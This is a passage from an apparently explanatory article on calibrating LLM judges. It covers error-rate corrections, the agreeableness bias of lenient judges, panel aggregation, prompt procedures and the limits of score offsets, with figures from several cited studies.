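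The corrected estimate has a wide margin of error, since dividing by 0.6 also magnifies every error in the estimated rates. With 100 good and 100 bad answers for calibration and an unlimited number of verdicts, the margin around an estimate of 50% is about 9 percentage points. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge is the better choice. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. Just above that level, the corrected judge is better only when roughly half the answers are good, but at 0.9 it is better whenever the share of good answers is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

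The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when this assumption fails. Two judges assessed answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Qwen's. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

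| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| Tuned average, calibrated for each model | +0.149 | +0.137 |

With shared error rates, the correction moved the estimate further from the truth, and its confidence interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. With separate rates, the intervals were about one unit wide, too wide to be useful. The tuned average ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the difference between them. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model compared, and treating every estimate with caution when this number is small or differs between models. A value of 0 means the judge is no better than chance. For Gemma's biology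 answers, the value was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other.

### Judges that accept too readily

*Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2025) reports the fullest trial of a correction for lenient judges. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, and all 14 then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found between 86.5% and 95.4% of each model's comments valid.

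Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The researchers call this agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides it because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge.

The study aimed to estimate what percentage of each model's comments were valid. The worst estimate by a single judge was 17.6 percentage points too low, at 75.2% for a model whose true figure was 92.8%, so even in this study the largest error was towards harshness rather than agreeableness.

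A majority vote of the 14 judges missed by up to 14.8 points. Much of this error came from the 9.7% of verdicts that were missing or unreadable, and repairing most of them reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, raised the share of invalid comments caught from 19.2% to 30.9% and lowered the largest error to 2.8 points. Missing verdicts had little effect on the veto. But the researchers chose the threshold of four using human labels, and on held-out data the largest error was 4.4 points. All 14 judges accepted roughly a quarter of the invalid comments, which no threshold could have caught.

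Their other method is a regression built on the same equation as the correction for yes-or-no verdicts. It uses 196 acceptance rates, one for each judge on each model, to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments for each of the 14 models, and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the 14 judges. Human labels for some of the models constrain the estimates. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With one labelled model, the method matched the best vote, and with five, the error was 1.2 points.

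Jain and colleagues describe this as a twofold improvement on the best vote. The comparison favours the regression, because its 1.2 is an average over six tests, each on the one model left unlabelled, while the veto's 2.8 is the worst of six errors. A fairer baseline is to ignore the judges and predict each model's figure from the average of the other five, which misses by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error, but it requires labelling five complete sets of comments.

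The regression also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges, which was not true in Fiedler's biology test. It corrects only the totals, so the developer can learn how common invalid comments are, but this does not help a pupil who receives one.

### Calibrating a group on its final score

Calibrating the members of a group separately doesn't correct their joint score, as the debates run by Song and colleagues show. On essays, the strict judge working alone needed an offset of +0.75 and the lenient one −0.09, an average of +0.33. Adding 0.33 to the consensus of 2.90 gives 3.23, still a quarter of a point below the human average. This gap is the interaction effect, which arises while the judges confer and can't be measured from their solo scores. The consensus needs an offset of +0.59, which can be calculated only from human scores for texts that have been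 through the whole debate.

When a panel takes the mean of its judges' scores, applying offsets before or after averaging gives the same result, but the order matters for other corrections. A regression line pulls a judge's scores towards the average to allow for that judge's errors. Averaging several judges already removes some of those errors, so correcting each judge separately pulls the panel's scores too far towards the average.

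*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends combining the judges first and then correcting the bias that remains. In its tests on pairwise comparisons, calibrating the full panel usually beat dropping the less accurate judges, because a weak judge with a predictable bias can still add information. But larger panels aren't always better. *VoirDire* (2026) found that its calibrated aggregation method improved on eleven of twelve datasets when the panel grew from its smallest size to its full size. On the twelfth, Review-5K, the average absolute error rose from 1.60 to 1.86. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) notes that a bigger panel also uses up human labels that the developer needs for calibration and testing.

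### Changing the procedure

Removing the cause of a shift is often better than correcting the scores afterwards. In Song and colleagues' essay experiment, neutral roles removed about two thirds of the error that the strict–lenient debate had added, and a single plain judge avoided all of it with a tenth of the calls. Adding an offset could raise the debate's scores to the right level, but it couldn't repair the ranking of the essays, which the single judge leaves intact.

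Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced halo in five of the six cheaper judges tested. The test did not show that separate calls make a judge less severe. They may well change its severity, as asking for one overall score did, so a developer who switches to them needs a new offset.

For pairwise comparisons, Soumik tested nine procedures in *Judging the Judges*. In the most successful one, the judge gave its reasoning and scored the answers on a rubric, then repeated the comparison with the answers in reverse order, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. On 400 comparisons, this procedure raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough that they could be due to chance. All five judges had almost no preference for either position beforehand, so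 the reversal may have helped mainly by producing ties where people had also judged the answers tied. Pairwise comparison can't detect severity, so these gains don't carry over to it.

#### Why a lenient prompt is a fragile remedy

A lenient prompt can also cancel a low bias, and the lenient judges in Song and colleagues' experiment came closest to the human averages. But an offset can be set to exactly the amount required, while a prompt's effect depends on the model. The strict prompt shifted scores by anywhere from almost nothing to well over half a point, and there is no reason to expect a lenient prompt to be more consistent across models.

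The lenient prompt can also erase differences between essays, because it sets a minimum score of 3 for any essay without an obvious flaw. A slightly weak essay that would have scored 2 may get the same 3 as an average one, and no later correction can separate them. If the next batch contains more of these slightly weak essays, the minimum raises more scores and the average becomes too high. The developer needs human-scored texts anyway to check that the prompt worked, and can use them to calculate an offset instead. The developer can apply the offset to saved scores and change it without running the judge again.

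### What corrections leave behind

Correcting scores with an offset or a straight line of positive slope does not change their order, so a judge that scored the worse of two essays higher still does after correction. Most of the error of 154 to 160 points left in the Brazilian trial comes from such misrankings and from errors in the human marks. Averaging the scores of different judges can reduce the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share.

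An offset also doesn't remove a shift that varies with quality. On the English set where the typical judge's signed error fell by 0.72 points from the weakest essays to the strongest, an offset that brings the average error to zero would leave scores about a third of a point too high for the weakest essays and about a third too low for the strongest. Correcting with a sloped line could reduce these errors, but the trend was reversed on the long narratives, so the developer has to estimate the slope separately for each kind of task.

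The same is true of the offset. Between the Brazilian and the English essays, the eleven judges' severity changed by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. Switching to a new model version has a similar effect, which monitoring with anchors can detect. In Sunkavalli's simulation of the switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, calibrating each version on 100 anchors reduced a false drop of 133 points to 0.1 on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of cases.

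All of these methods that use human scores treat them as correct. If the Brazilian correction services mark too generously, calibration will raise model scores that were right.
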